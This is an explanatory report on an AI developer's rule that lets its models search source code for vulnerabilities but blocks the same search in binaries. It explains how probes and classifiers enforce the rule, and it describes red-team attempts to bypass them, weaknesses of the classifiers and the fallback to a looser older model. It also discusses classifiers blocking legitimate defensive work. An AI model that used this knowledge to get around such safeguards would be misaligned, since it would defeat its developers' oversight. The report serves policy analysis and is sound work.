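# Source code, binaries and the line between defensive and offensive AI help in cybersecurity

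## What are source code and binaries, and what does security work do with them?

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python that people can read and change. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates this text into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run. Security specialists look for flaws in both forms and increasingly use AI models to help.

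Suppose two people ask the same model to find flaws in the same accounting program. One supplies the source code, and the other supplies the binary, the compiled file that the company ships to customers. Both files have the same weaknesses, apart from the odd flaw that a compiler introduces, and a list of them would be as useful to a criminal whichever file it came from. That is a reason to treat both people alike. But few people outside the company have the source code, while every customer has the binary, so the person with the source code is more likely to be able to fix what the model finds. How much that difference should matter depends partly on what each kind of file contains.

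### What compilation removes, and what tools can recover

Take a function, a small named unit of a program, from an online shop:

```c
/* Orders of 50 euros or more ship free. */
int shipping_cost(int order_total)
{
    if (order_total >= 50)
        return 0;
    return 5;
}
```

The top line is a comment, a note for human readers that the compiler skips. The word `int` gives the type of a value, here a whole number. For the processor in an ordinary PC, a compiler can reduce all of this to seventeen bytes, written here in hexadecimal:

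```
83 FF 31 7E 06 B8 00 00 00 00 C3 B8 05 00 00 00 C3
```

The compiled code still gives free shipping on an order of 60 and charges 5 on an order of 20. Compilation has removed the comment, the names `shipping_cost` and `order_total`, and any hint that the numbers are euros. It has also replaced the 50 with 49, which is 31 in hexadecimal and appears as the third byte, because the compiled code tests whether the total is 49 or less. A programmer who had written the test that way could have ended up with the same seventeen bytes, and nobody could tell from the bytes which version was the source. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how well language models recover source code, call compilation many-to-one for this reason and conclude that no tool can recover the original text with certainty.

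Larger programs lose more information when they are compiled. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes how loops and conditions turn into bare jumps from one instruction to another, and how a structured record, such as a customer's name and address, may show up only as reads at certain distances from a point in memory. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster, for instance by copying one function into the middle of another, which makes the binary even harder to match to its source. Some software makers, including Microsoft for Windows, publish debug symbols, which are files that restore some of the lost information by matching function names to places in the binary.

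For someone looking for flaws, the missing comment can matter as much as the missing names. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, a customer whose order came to exactly 50 euros would be charged for shipping. A reader of the source code could spot the mistake by comparing the line with the comment above it. With only the binary, a reader would see that the program charges for shipping on orders up to and including 50 euros, but could not know that the shop had promised otherwise.

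Two kinds of tool work backwards from the binary. A disassembler writes the bytes out as the instructions they stand for (the explanations on the right are added):

```
      cmp  edi, 49      compare the input with 49
      jle  L1           if it is 49 or less, jump to L1
      mov  eax, 0       otherwise the answer is 0
      ret               return the answer
L1:   mov  eax, 5       the answer is 5
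      ret               return the answer
```

A decompiler goes further and builds an approximation of source code. As Kohli and colleagues describe the usual sequence, the tool disassembles the file, converts the instructions into an intermediate form that does not depend on the processor, traces how data and control move through the program, infers types where it can, and prints the result in something close to C. For the shipping function the output would look roughly like this:

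```c
undefined4 FUN_00101129(int param_1)
{
    undefined4 uVar1;

    if (param_1 < 50)
        uVar1 = 5;
    else
        uVar1 = 0;
    return uVar1;
}
```

A C programmer can follow this easily. It restores the program's logic but not its meaning. `undefined4` stands for four bytes of unknown type, and `uVar1` is an automatic label. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that such placeholders keep the unresolved parts of the analysis visible. Language models can replace them with sensible names and tidy the code, which makes it much easier to read, but Kohli and colleagues warn that a model may also produce flawless-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the binary.

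Decompilers are well-established tools. According to Shimane and colleagues, programmers built the earliest ones in the 1960s to move software from one type of computer to another. The commercial decompiler Hex-Rays made C-like output the standard in 2007, and since 2019 anyone has been able to download Ghidra, an open-source decompiler from the US National Security Agency. Decompilation is one part of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its binary. Reverse engineering also includes running the program and watching how it behaves.

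### From flaw to patch or exploit

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could use to attack a system. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reporting, reproduces definitions from the standards agency NIST that cover security procedures and internal controls as well as code. Under these definitions, a careless rule for resetting passwords would count. Source code and binaries matter for the narrower class of weaknesses in the software itself.

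Security work starts with finding possible vulnerabilities, by reading the code or feeding the program unusual input. Many of these suspected flaws turn out not to be real, so they have to be confirmed. The standard evidence is a proof of concept, an input that reliably triggers the flaw, typically by crashing the program. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a strict version of this check. The researchers gave models the repairs for 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and accepted a proof of concept only if it crashed the unrepaired version but not the repaired one, which ruled out crashes caused by unrelated faults.

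Up to this point, a defender and an attacker may do the same things. The defender then writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and gets it onto users' machines. The attacker instead writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. A crash falls short of an exploit because it stops the program without giving the attacker control of it. Xiao and colleagues counted an exploit as successful only if it read a secret from a file that JavaScript in the test had no permission to access. With its safeguards off, the model Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working crash for 11 of the 18 flaws and an exploit for only two.

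Defenders write exploits too, so the division doesn't strictly separate them from attackers. Penetration testers need exploits to break into the networks of the organisations that hire them, and researchers need them to persuade a sceptical software maker that a flaw is serious. But somebody who wants to repair a program can often stop once the flaw is confirmed, whereas an attacker still needs an exploit to break in.

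A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public and has a patch, which some users have not installed. Attackers can exploit an n-day during the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation. The patch itself helps them, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the maker changed and work out why. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped it. Xiao and colleagues argue that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

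Counts of "zero-days" depend on how the term is defined. NIST's glossary defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and reports 90 for the year. Google's definition excludes a flaw that a researcher finds and the maker fixes before attackers exploit it. The broader definition, a flaw unknown to the maker, suits a discussion of what AI models should help to find because it includes flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

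### Other things a user can hand to a model

Source code and binaries are both artifacts, which are things a user gives a model to work on. Security work involves several other kinds of artifact, and a policy could sort requests by any of them.

| Artifact | What it is | Source code or binary? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A change that repairs a flaw | Either: a list of altered lines for open-source software, replacement binaries for most commercial products |
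| Firmware image | The built-in software of a device such as a router, packed into one file | Mostly binary, often with readable scripts and settings inside |
| Malware sample | A copy of a hostile program, often from a victim's machine | Usually binary, sometimes a readable script |
| Log | A system's record of logins, errors and other events | Neither |
| Network capture | A recording of the data that crossed a connection | Neither, though it can contain programs in transit |
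| Live system | A running machine or service that the model can operate | Neither; the user may hand over no file at all |

The bottom three rows cover a significant part of security work. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a think-tank briefing on a code scanner that Anthropic released in February 2026, notes that security failures often come from how an organisation configures its systems, from login procedures and from user behaviour. None of these can be seen by reading source code. Log analysis and the response to a break-in therefore remain separate work with separate tools, and a rule that covers only source code and binaries does not settle how to treat them.

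### Who holds source code

For most commercial software, the maker and the contractors who work on it have the source code, while customers get the binary. Open-source code is public, so the maker, the customer and the attacker can all read it. Xiao and colleagues worked with both kinds of software. Mozilla publishes the source code for Firefox, so they could give the models the lines that each patch changed. For the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system, they had to use compiled files and the output of a decompiler because outsiders don't have the source code.

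Someone who has the source code for a closed product is usually an insider, but may instead have stolen it. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign, which Google attributes to espionage groups linked to China, in which intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. Charrier and colleagues suggest that the intruders could use it to find new vulnerabilities in the companies' products, and so reach the companies' customers as well. We can infer almost nothing about someone from their having an open product's source code.

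### Dual use, and the appeal of a test on the input

Security people call a capability dual use when it serves both defence and attack, and finding vulnerabilities is the standard example. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the capabilities that let a security team find and fix a vulnerability can also help a malicious actor exploit it. CSIS makes the same point about experts who use AI to find weaknesses faster and then write patches or exploits, depending on their aims.

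A model cannot see a user's intent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The request reads the same whether the user is testing their company's own product or starting a break-in. Asking users to explain their purpose does not help much, since a liar can give an equally convincing explanation. Yet the explanation can determine whether a model complies. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for identical actions, collecting files likely to contain passwords from cloud storage and then deleting the access logs, and changed only the introductory words. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other.

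They propose judging a request by its technical content and disregarding its stated purpose. Whether a file is source code or a binary is about the simplest technical content to check. Software can usually tell a compiled file from a page of C without analyzing what the code does, and the result doesn't depend on what the user says about the file. Users can also predict which requests will be accepted, which is hard when the decision depends on a guess about their motives. These are considerable advantages for a company that handles requests from a very large number of strangers.

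An artifact-type rule, which sorts requests by whether they involve source code or binaries, doesn't account for the task. Linder and colleagues grade four requests about the same Python codebase by how much each contributes to an attack. A check for syntax errors contributes nothing, and a scan for vulnerabilities contributes a little. A request to write exploits for whatever the scan finds covers the main technical work, and a request to find targets on the internet and run the exploits against them covers nearly all of it. All four requests involve source code, so an artifact-type rule also needs some limit on what the model may do with the file. Anthropic combined the two in July 2026 when, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it opened vulnerability finding in source code to every user and kept the same work on binaries blocked by default.

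## Which AI rule separates source code from binaries, and how is it enforced?

Anthropic published its rule on 24 July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. The rule allows searching for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level but blocks it in compiled binaries. Anthropic's one-sentence justification is that searching binaries is "more commonly an offensive technique". It accepts that some people have innocent reasons to do this, and it offers exemptions to security professionals it has vetted.

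The rule permits help with source code for a separate reason. Finding bugs is a routine part of writing secure software, and Anthropic expects that engineers and hobbyists who can do it will introduce fewer new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic justifies the block with a factual claim about who searches binaries, but it published no figures to support that claim. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, describes the method as "more likely to be associated with malicious actors", and the system card adds that binary work "skews towards malicious use by attackers without source code access". These phrases could mean that most people who search binaries are attackers. They could also mean that attackers are only a larger minority among people with binaries than elsewhere, which would be a much weaker reason to block everyone.

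The system card includes charts of how often the filters block each kind of request. Anthropic sampled real vulnerability-finding requests, had a language model grade them, and compared the block rates of several Claude models. But the chart labels already presuppose which requests are harmful. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the binary requests "violative" and the source-code requests "defensive". A high block rate on binaries is therefore evidence that the filters follow the rule, but not that the people who sent the binaries were attackers.

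Anthropic also doesn't define "source code" or "binaries". That makes little difference for a page of C or a shipped program, but users must guess how the rule treats material in between, such as decompiler output.

### The categories that the rule amended

Opus 5 took most of its cyber safeguards from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic first released in June 2026. Fable 5 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, is limited to vetted users. US export controls interrupted the release, and Fable 5 was back with a new classifier by 1 July, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic then published a four-category list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block.

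| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, copying stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
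| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, including ways of evading security software. It prohibits them anyway because they help attackers much more than defenders and appear often in real attacks. Anthropic regards work in the high-risk dual use category, such as penetration testing, as normal for security professionals. Whether a penetration test is legitimate depends on who carries it out and whether the system's owner has agreed.

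Most entries on the list describe an action. A few depend on the target, so assessing the security of industrial control systems, telephone networks or payment systems counts as high-risk. The entry for vulnerability finding depends on difficulty, because Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find ordinary flaws but not the very complex ones that usually take a top expert. No entry depends on whether the user supplies source code or a binary.

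The benign category includes a common kind of binary analysis, in which an analyst reverse engineers malware to learn, for example, which files it has stolen. The Opus 5 rule restricts only the search for flaws to attack, so as written it doesn't stop anyone from asking what a suspicious binary does.

Harmless binary work seems to have set off the cyber classifiers before Anthropic announced any rule about binaries. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports from the Fable 5 system card that Anthropic published no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench. This programming test involves reconstructing a compiled program, which triggered the classifiers.

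The difficulty limit on vulnerability finding was awkward to apply in advance, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The Opus 5 rule avoids this problem for source code, where Anthropic now allows vulnerability finding with no stated exception for difficult flaws. Anthropic doesn't mention the problem when it explains the rule.

That was a substantial concession, because it gave the public a model nearly as good at finding flaws in source code as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the two with the safeguards off on OSS-Fuzz, an internal test built from 228 open-source projects. Opus 5 produced at least a crash on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. The gap was wider in exploiting the flaws, with Mythos 5 taking full control of the program on 13 targets and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic continued to block exploit writing.

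### From request to block

When someone asks Opus 5 to look for flaws in a compiled program, the model produces activations, large sets of numbers that encode information about the text so far. Anthropic has trained a small detector, called a probe, to check these activations for patterns that suggest dangerous cyber work. Anthropic runs the probe on all traffic, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity.

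If the probe flags the exchange, a classifier examines it. The classifier is a separate language model that Anthropic has trained for this purpose. The decision to block combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. Most conversations never reach the classifier, so Anthropic can use a larger and slower model there than it could for all traffic.

Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges, then added attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works alone for many steps, since these could enable large-scale abuse. The two-stage design predates the rule. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes the same arrangement for Fable 5 in June. *Section 3*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitored three categories of use.

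At both stages, Anthropic relies on systems that have learned from examples to recognize a forbidden exchange, rather than on a simple check of the file type. The rule concerns the task as well as the file, so a check of the file alone would also stop the malware analyst. But learned systems make mistakes, so a user who knows the rule can't be certain how the classifier will treat a particular request. This removes some of the predictability that makes a rule based on artifact type attractive.

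The conversation usually continues after a block. In Anthropic's chat and coding apps, flagged requests go by default to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers building on Opus 5 can turn on the same fallback. Opus 4.8 is much weaker at this work and produced a crash on only 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. Its safeguards are also looser. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Opus 5 catch a far larger share of harmful cyber requests than those on earlier models outside the Fable line. Some people who send binaries may therefore still get help from Opus 4.8, but of lower quality.

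Anthropic also tests whether people can get around the classifiers. In its own test, an automated attacker could call the protected model up to 400 times, was told each time it was blocked, and could go back and try another approach. It rarely succeeded against Opus 5. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to get around the safeguards and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely.

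These good results bear only indirectly on the rule about binaries. The tasks in Anthropic's own test included ransomware, data theft, attacks through known vulnerabilities and programs that copy themselves to other machines, but Anthropic doesn't list searching a binary for unknown flaws. Ransomware may also be easier for a classifier to recognise, because a request to encrypt a victim's files looks very different from ordinary programming, while a request to look for flaws in source code and one to look for them in a binary can differ only in the attached file.

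### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers harmless or nearly so. In an invented example, a classifier scores every exchange for danger from 0 to 100, and most of the requests Anthropic wants to stop score above 70. With the cut-off at 70, a disguised exploit request that scored 60 would get through. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would stop it, but would also stop a student's innocent question that scored 50. The band between 40 and 70 is the safety margin.

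Anthropic can widen or narrow this band without changing its policy on what people may do. For Fable 5 it chose a wider band than for earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Much of the low-risk dual-use category fell inside the band, including searches for vulnerabilities that other tools could already find. This is how Anthropic could say that it did not seek to block all vulnerability finding on Fable 5, and then about three weeks later describe Opus 5 as the model on which it had "unblocked" vulnerability finding in source code.

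A developer whose scan of source code fails can't conclude that Anthropic forbids such scans, because the classifiers' safety margin may have blocked a request that the policy allows. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, partly because they mistakenly block less ordinary defensive programming.

### The rule on later models

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The permission for source code and the block on binaries are unchanged in the system card. It justifies them in almost the same sentence as before and again gives no figures on who searches binaries. The margin is wider than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Anthropic expected fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than on Opus 5.

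Test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model without Fable's safeguards, help to explain that combination. It was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws, with a crash on 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, but it was far better at exploiting them. In a test that started from known crashes in part of the Firefox browser, it wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic lets everyone use the ability to find flaws but blocks the ability to exploit them, so a classifier that wrongly let a request through would now do more harm. A wider margin reduces that risk.

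The Fable 5.1 card's claim that the model gives no uplift over the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks can hold only for the work that Anthropic blocks. Anthropic reports that its classifiers consistently intervened on all of its cyber tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8, but those tests all involve producing exploits or steps towards them. Under the rule, someone who only wants to find flaws in source code should get an answer from Fable 5.1 itself, which is probably much better at that task than Opus 4.8.

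Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the safeguards "enforce the same policy" as those on Opus 5, with a wider margin that it describes as temporary. The distinction between source code and binaries therefore carried over. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch announcement, describes these as the safeguards Anthropic developed for its most capable models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, soon became the first in the Sonnet line to have them, according to Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic described the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and acknowledged that they "block most cyber work".

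There is less evidence about Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic refers to "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and invites organisations that need more to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card, that the two versions differ only in their safeguards. Both descriptions fit the July rule, but they would also fit a stricter one. Anthropic probably kept the permission for source code, since it had done so for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

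These documents all concern Anthropic's models, so they don't show whether OpenAI, Google or any other developer has published a rule that separates source code from binaries.

### Did the permission for source code disappear?

Most users are more likely to read a help page than a system card, and Anthropic has changed the help page for its vetting scheme. An October 2026 version of the page, *Cyber Verification Program*, said all users could still use the generally available models for secure code review, threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), patching known issues, "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code" and sorting through security alerts. A later version leaves out threat modelling and finding vulnerabilities. It still carries an update notice from 6 October, but it also lists Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic must have edited it in November or later.

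The list is probably shorter because Anthropic edited the page for length. It rewrote the whole page and dropped threat modelling from the same sentence, although there is no sign that it has begun to restrict that work. Reviewing code for security also consists largely of looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic would have had good reason to announce a reversal, because in July it presented the permission as an important benefit for its coding customers. There is no good evidence that the rule changed with the wording, but a developer who reads only the newer page will no longer find a clear promise that everyone may look for vulnerabilities in source code.

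Anthropic's system cards allow vulnerability finding in source code regardless of who owns it, but the October version of the help page includes the words "your own". Read literally, those words would exclude a developer who checks an open-source library before using it in a product, and a volunteer who looks for flaws in someone else's public project in order to report them. A classifier usually can't tell who owns a piece of code, so "your own" probably describes the user Anthropic has in mind rather than a condition it enforces. The phrase still reflects the rule's assumption that people with source code are mostly looking after their own software.

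Anthropic's treatment of malware analysis has changed more since July, when it counted malware reverse engineering as benign and did not intend its classifiers to block it. In October it warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised professionals to apply for vetted access if that happened. The later page lists malware analysis under Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers for vetted users. That tier also covers incident response, which was on the July benign list too, so it seems to include work that Anthropic permits in principle but often blocks by mistake. An analyst without vetted access can still give a malware sample to a general model, but with less assurance than in July that the request will go through.

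## What do defenders need binaries for?

Security analysts get a good deal of software only as binaries. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) give malware, commercial applications, old components and other companies' programs as examples, and point out that analysts still have to understand and secure them. Anthropic's rule, however, rests partly on the idea that defenders can do most of their work from source code, so blocking the search for flaws in binaries does little to hinder them.

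The rule blocks only vulnerability finding, and many defenders open binaries for other reasons. How much the rule hinders them depends on what each job involves.

| Defensive job | Why there is no usable source code | What the defender wants to know | Does the job involve looking for flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | The attacker keeps it | What the program does and how to detect it | Rarely |
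| Incident response | The attacker keeps it | What the intruder's programs did, and where else they are | Rarely |
| Auditing purchased software or firmware | The maker keeps it | Whether the product is safe to use | Yes |
| Checking a patch or build | The maker keeps it, or it may not match the shipped file | Whether the file contains what it should | Often |
| Maintaining old programs | Somebody lost it, or the maker has closed | How the program works and whether it is safe to keep running | Sometimes |

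### Malware and break-ins

A malware analyst usually starts from a compiled file. *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 21 professional analysts from 18 companies, including IBM, Cisco and a large financial institution. Most of the analysts handled between 5 and 20 samples a week. The samples came from customers, public collections such as VirusTotal, and colleagues in incident response, who investigate and repair break-ins and pass on the hostile programs they find on a victim's network.

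The analysts' next steps depended on what they needed. One wanted only to extract the web addresses and file fingerprints that would let a firewall block the malware. Twelve wanted to know how the program behaved, such as which files it changed and which servers it contacted, so they could detect related malware or write reports for clients. Seven studied the methods of particular groups of attackers across many attacks. Most analysts began by running the sample on an isolated machine or pulling out any readable text, and some turned to detailed reverse engineering only when the malware hid its behaviour.

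In this kind of work, an analyst mostly needs a model to explain what a program does. Anthropic's rule allows that, even if its classifiers sometimes block it by mistake. A mistaken block can be harmful because the work is urgent. One analyst told Yong Wong and colleagues that malware often stops being active within hours, or days at most. An analyst who had to apply for vetted access first might get help only after the sample no longer mattered.

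Malware analysts sometimes look for flaws. An error in how ransomware encrypts a victim's files may let the victim recover them without paying. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, remark that malware analysts are in a sense also seeking an exploit, because they want a pattern in the code that they can use to detect an attack or recover from it. One analyst they observed suspected that a malware sample used a published encryption method called Blowfish, so he ran an open-source version of Blowfish and the malware on the same file to find out whether the attacker had modified the method. Looking for a weakness in ransomware means looking for a vulnerability in a binary, and Anthropic's rule states no exception for it.

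Some of the most specialised analysts in the study by Yong Wong and colleagues wrote programs that imitated malware. One analyst reproduced an attacker's techniques in an isolated test environment and switched on various protections to see which worked. Another imitated malware's communications to collect information from the attackers' servers. If either analyst asked an AI for help, a classifier could easily mistake the request for one to write malware.

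### Software that somebody else made

When a company buys a payroll program or a network router, its security team or a hired consultant may want to look for weaknesses before connecting the product to anything important. The maker has little reason to give them the source code. The rule blocks this defensive job more clearly than any other, because the purpose of the audit is to find flaws.

Firmware audits present the same difficulty. Two of the 16 reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues observed chose firmware as their example, and one of those two worked on a router. *Decomperson* (2022), a study of how people decompile programs, lists firmware re-hosting, vulnerability analysis and malware detection as tasks that require analysts to reverse engineer a binary first. Re-hosting means running a device's firmware on another machine, where it is easier to test.

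A customer who finds a flaw in a program usually can't fix it, but can report it to the maker, switch off the affected feature, keep the device off the internet or buy a different product. Many independent researchers also look for flaws in products they did not make and report them, sometimes for company rewards called bug bounties.

Customers also need to check patches. Before taking equipment out of service to install an update, a hospital may want to confirm that the update fixes a dangerous flaw. If the product is closed-source, somebody has to examine the new binary or test whether the flaw is still there. Attackers study patches in the same way, and a model that receives only the old and new files has no evidence of who sent them.

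Defenders who have the source code may still need the binary to check a build, the finished file that a compiler and other tools produce from that source. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders tampered with the company's build process so that its network-management product contained a hidden way in. Reviewing the developers' source code would not have revealed it.

Compilers can also introduce weaknesses without an attacker's involvement. A programmer might write an instruction to erase a password from memory after use. If the program never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove the instruction as unnecessary. A reviewer who read only the source would conclude that the program erases the password, and would have to examine the binary to find that it doesn't.

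The last group is old programs. Suppose a laboratory runs an instrument with software from a company that closed fifteen years ago. Nobody can find the source code, and the laboratory can't afford a new instrument. Anthropic's rule as written doesn't prevent an engineer from reverse engineering the software to make it work with a newer computer. But the rule blocks the request if the engineer asks whether someone on the same network could take control of the instrument, and the company no longer exists to answer that question from the source code.

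OpenAI treats work on binaries as defensive. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists malware analysis, binary reverse engineering and patch validation among the tasks for which vetted defenders get fewer refusals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* says an earlier model was designed partly to let professionals check compiled software for vulnerabilities without the source code. OpenAI gives no figures on how many defenders do this work, but it evidently expected demand, since it built binary analysis into a product for them.

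### What studies of reverse engineers found

*Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), an interview study led by Votipka, compared how 25 testers and hackers looked for software vulnerabilities. The testers worked inside companies and checked software before release, while the hackers worked from outside, mostly after release and often for bug bounties. Both groups followed similar steps but got different results, largely because their experience had given them different knowledge of security.

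A tester works for or with the people who write the program and can ask them how a feature should behave. An outside hacker often has to work that out from the product. Votipka and colleagues found in their interviews that reverse engineering is an important part of finding vulnerabilities. Testers usually examine whatever their employer assigns, while hackers can choose a target because it is interesting or the reward is good.

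The "hackers" in this study were white-hat hackers, who look for flaws legitimately so that they can be fixed. The study therefore can't be used to compare criminals with defenders. It does undercut the assumption that defenders will have source code. An outside researcher and an in-house tester may be looking for the same flaw in a closed product for the same reason, but only the tester is likely to have the source code.

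In their later study, Votipka and colleagues recruited 16 experienced reverse engineers through online forums, conferences and security organisations. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Each chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the work on a shared screen while the interviewer asked about their decisions. The original work had taken them from several hours to weeks.

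All of them worked in roughly three phases. They first got an overview of the program, then scanned the promising parts, and finally tested specific guesses, usually by running the code. Votipka and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that malware analysts and vulnerability finders generally followed the same process. The two groups differed in the details. For example, vulnerability finders looked at how a program managed memory, while malware analysts looked at how it used the network.

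That similarity makes Anthropic's rule hard to apply, because both jobs involve asking many of the same questions, such as what a function does or where its input comes from. A classifier that blocks these questions will stop malware analysts, and one that allows them will help people looking for flaws.

Reverse engineering is also slow, and skilled people are scarce. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) gave 72 people two small programs to reverse engineer. The 33 experts averaged 92 minutes for both programs, and the 39 novices averaged 340. These averages make the evidence for a gap look stronger than it is, because the researchers used completion time to decide who counted as an expert. A fairer comparison uses how often participants said they reverse engineered programs. Those who did it least averaged 301 minutes, and the three who did it every day averaged 40.

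Mantovani and colleagues also state that there are too few experts to meet society's security needs. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of twelve security professionals, states that there are too few penetration testers, so much software doesn't get enough testing. Both works give the shortage as a reason for their research, but neither set out to measure it. If they are right, defenders have much to gain from a model that can do part of the work.

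### What AI adds to their work

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested how much AI helps reverse engineers. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two test programs each, with an AI assistant for one randomly chosen program. They scored each person's understanding and divided the score by the time taken. With the assistant, novices roughly doubled their rate and reached the experts' level, while experts gained little.

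The experiment ran in 2024 and 2025, and the models have improved since. Doria and colleagues later gave the same two programs to AI agents working on their own and compared the agents with the ten people who did best on each program. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 matched those people's understanding to within one point out of seven. The agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the human group averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. On small programs like these, experts could probably now save a lot of time too.

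Opus 4.8 is also the fallback for requests that Anthropic blocks on Opus 5. A malware analyst whose harmless question triggers a block may still get a good answer if the older model's own safeguards allow it. Someone auditing a large product is likely to lose more, because the older model's weakness at finding flaws matters more in that work.

Basque and colleagues also surveyed 153 people who had used AI for reverse engineering. Asked why they reverse engineered software, 110 chose hobby or passion, 87 competitions, 79 work or research and 55 academic studies (they could choose more than one). Many of the competitions are capture-the-flag contests, where players often have to find a weakness planted in a small program. A student practising for one sends a model the same kind of request that Anthropic blocks, although nobody depends on the program or needs to defend it. The exemptions for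 vetted professionals don't obviously help hobbyists.

The survey can't show how many reverse engineers are attackers. The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts, 43% of the respondents were students, and a criminal would have had no reason to answer honestly. The survey is better evidence of what people ask for. A hundred respondents listed summarising a function among their most frequent requests, 76 listed making code easier to read, and only 29 listed finding vulnerabilities. If classifiers could cleanly separate that last request from the others, blocking it would leave most of this activity unaffected. But someone looking for vulnerabilities would also want summaries and readable code.

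Some defenders can't use a commercial model at all. *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) describes engineers on isolated networks who have limited ability to share files. Unless their employer runs a model on its own machines, they probably can't send a binary to an AI company, whatever that company's policy is.

### Why permission for source code may serve most defenders

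The studies so far concern people who reverse engineer software or test its security for a living, for study or for fun. A researcher who recruits malware analysts will find that they need binaries, so these studies don't show what share of all defensive work starts from a binary. Votipka and colleagues say that a study like theirs can't establish how common a practice is, and *Decomperson* cautions that existing studies of human reverse engineers are small.

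Software developers are a far larger group than reverse engineers, and most of the code they want to secure is their own. They have the source, know what the program should do, and can change it. Many have no security specialist to help them. Permission to search source code is enough for a developer at a small company who wants to check a login page before releasing it. Anthropic's choice is easy to defend if it is judged by the number of people it helps.

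Developers can also fix what they find, often the same day, and the patch then protects every customer who installs it. For example, OpenAI's code scanner, Codex Security, monitors a project's source code and proposes repairs. Help Net Security reported that by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, the scanner had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. OpenAI had also extended free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects.

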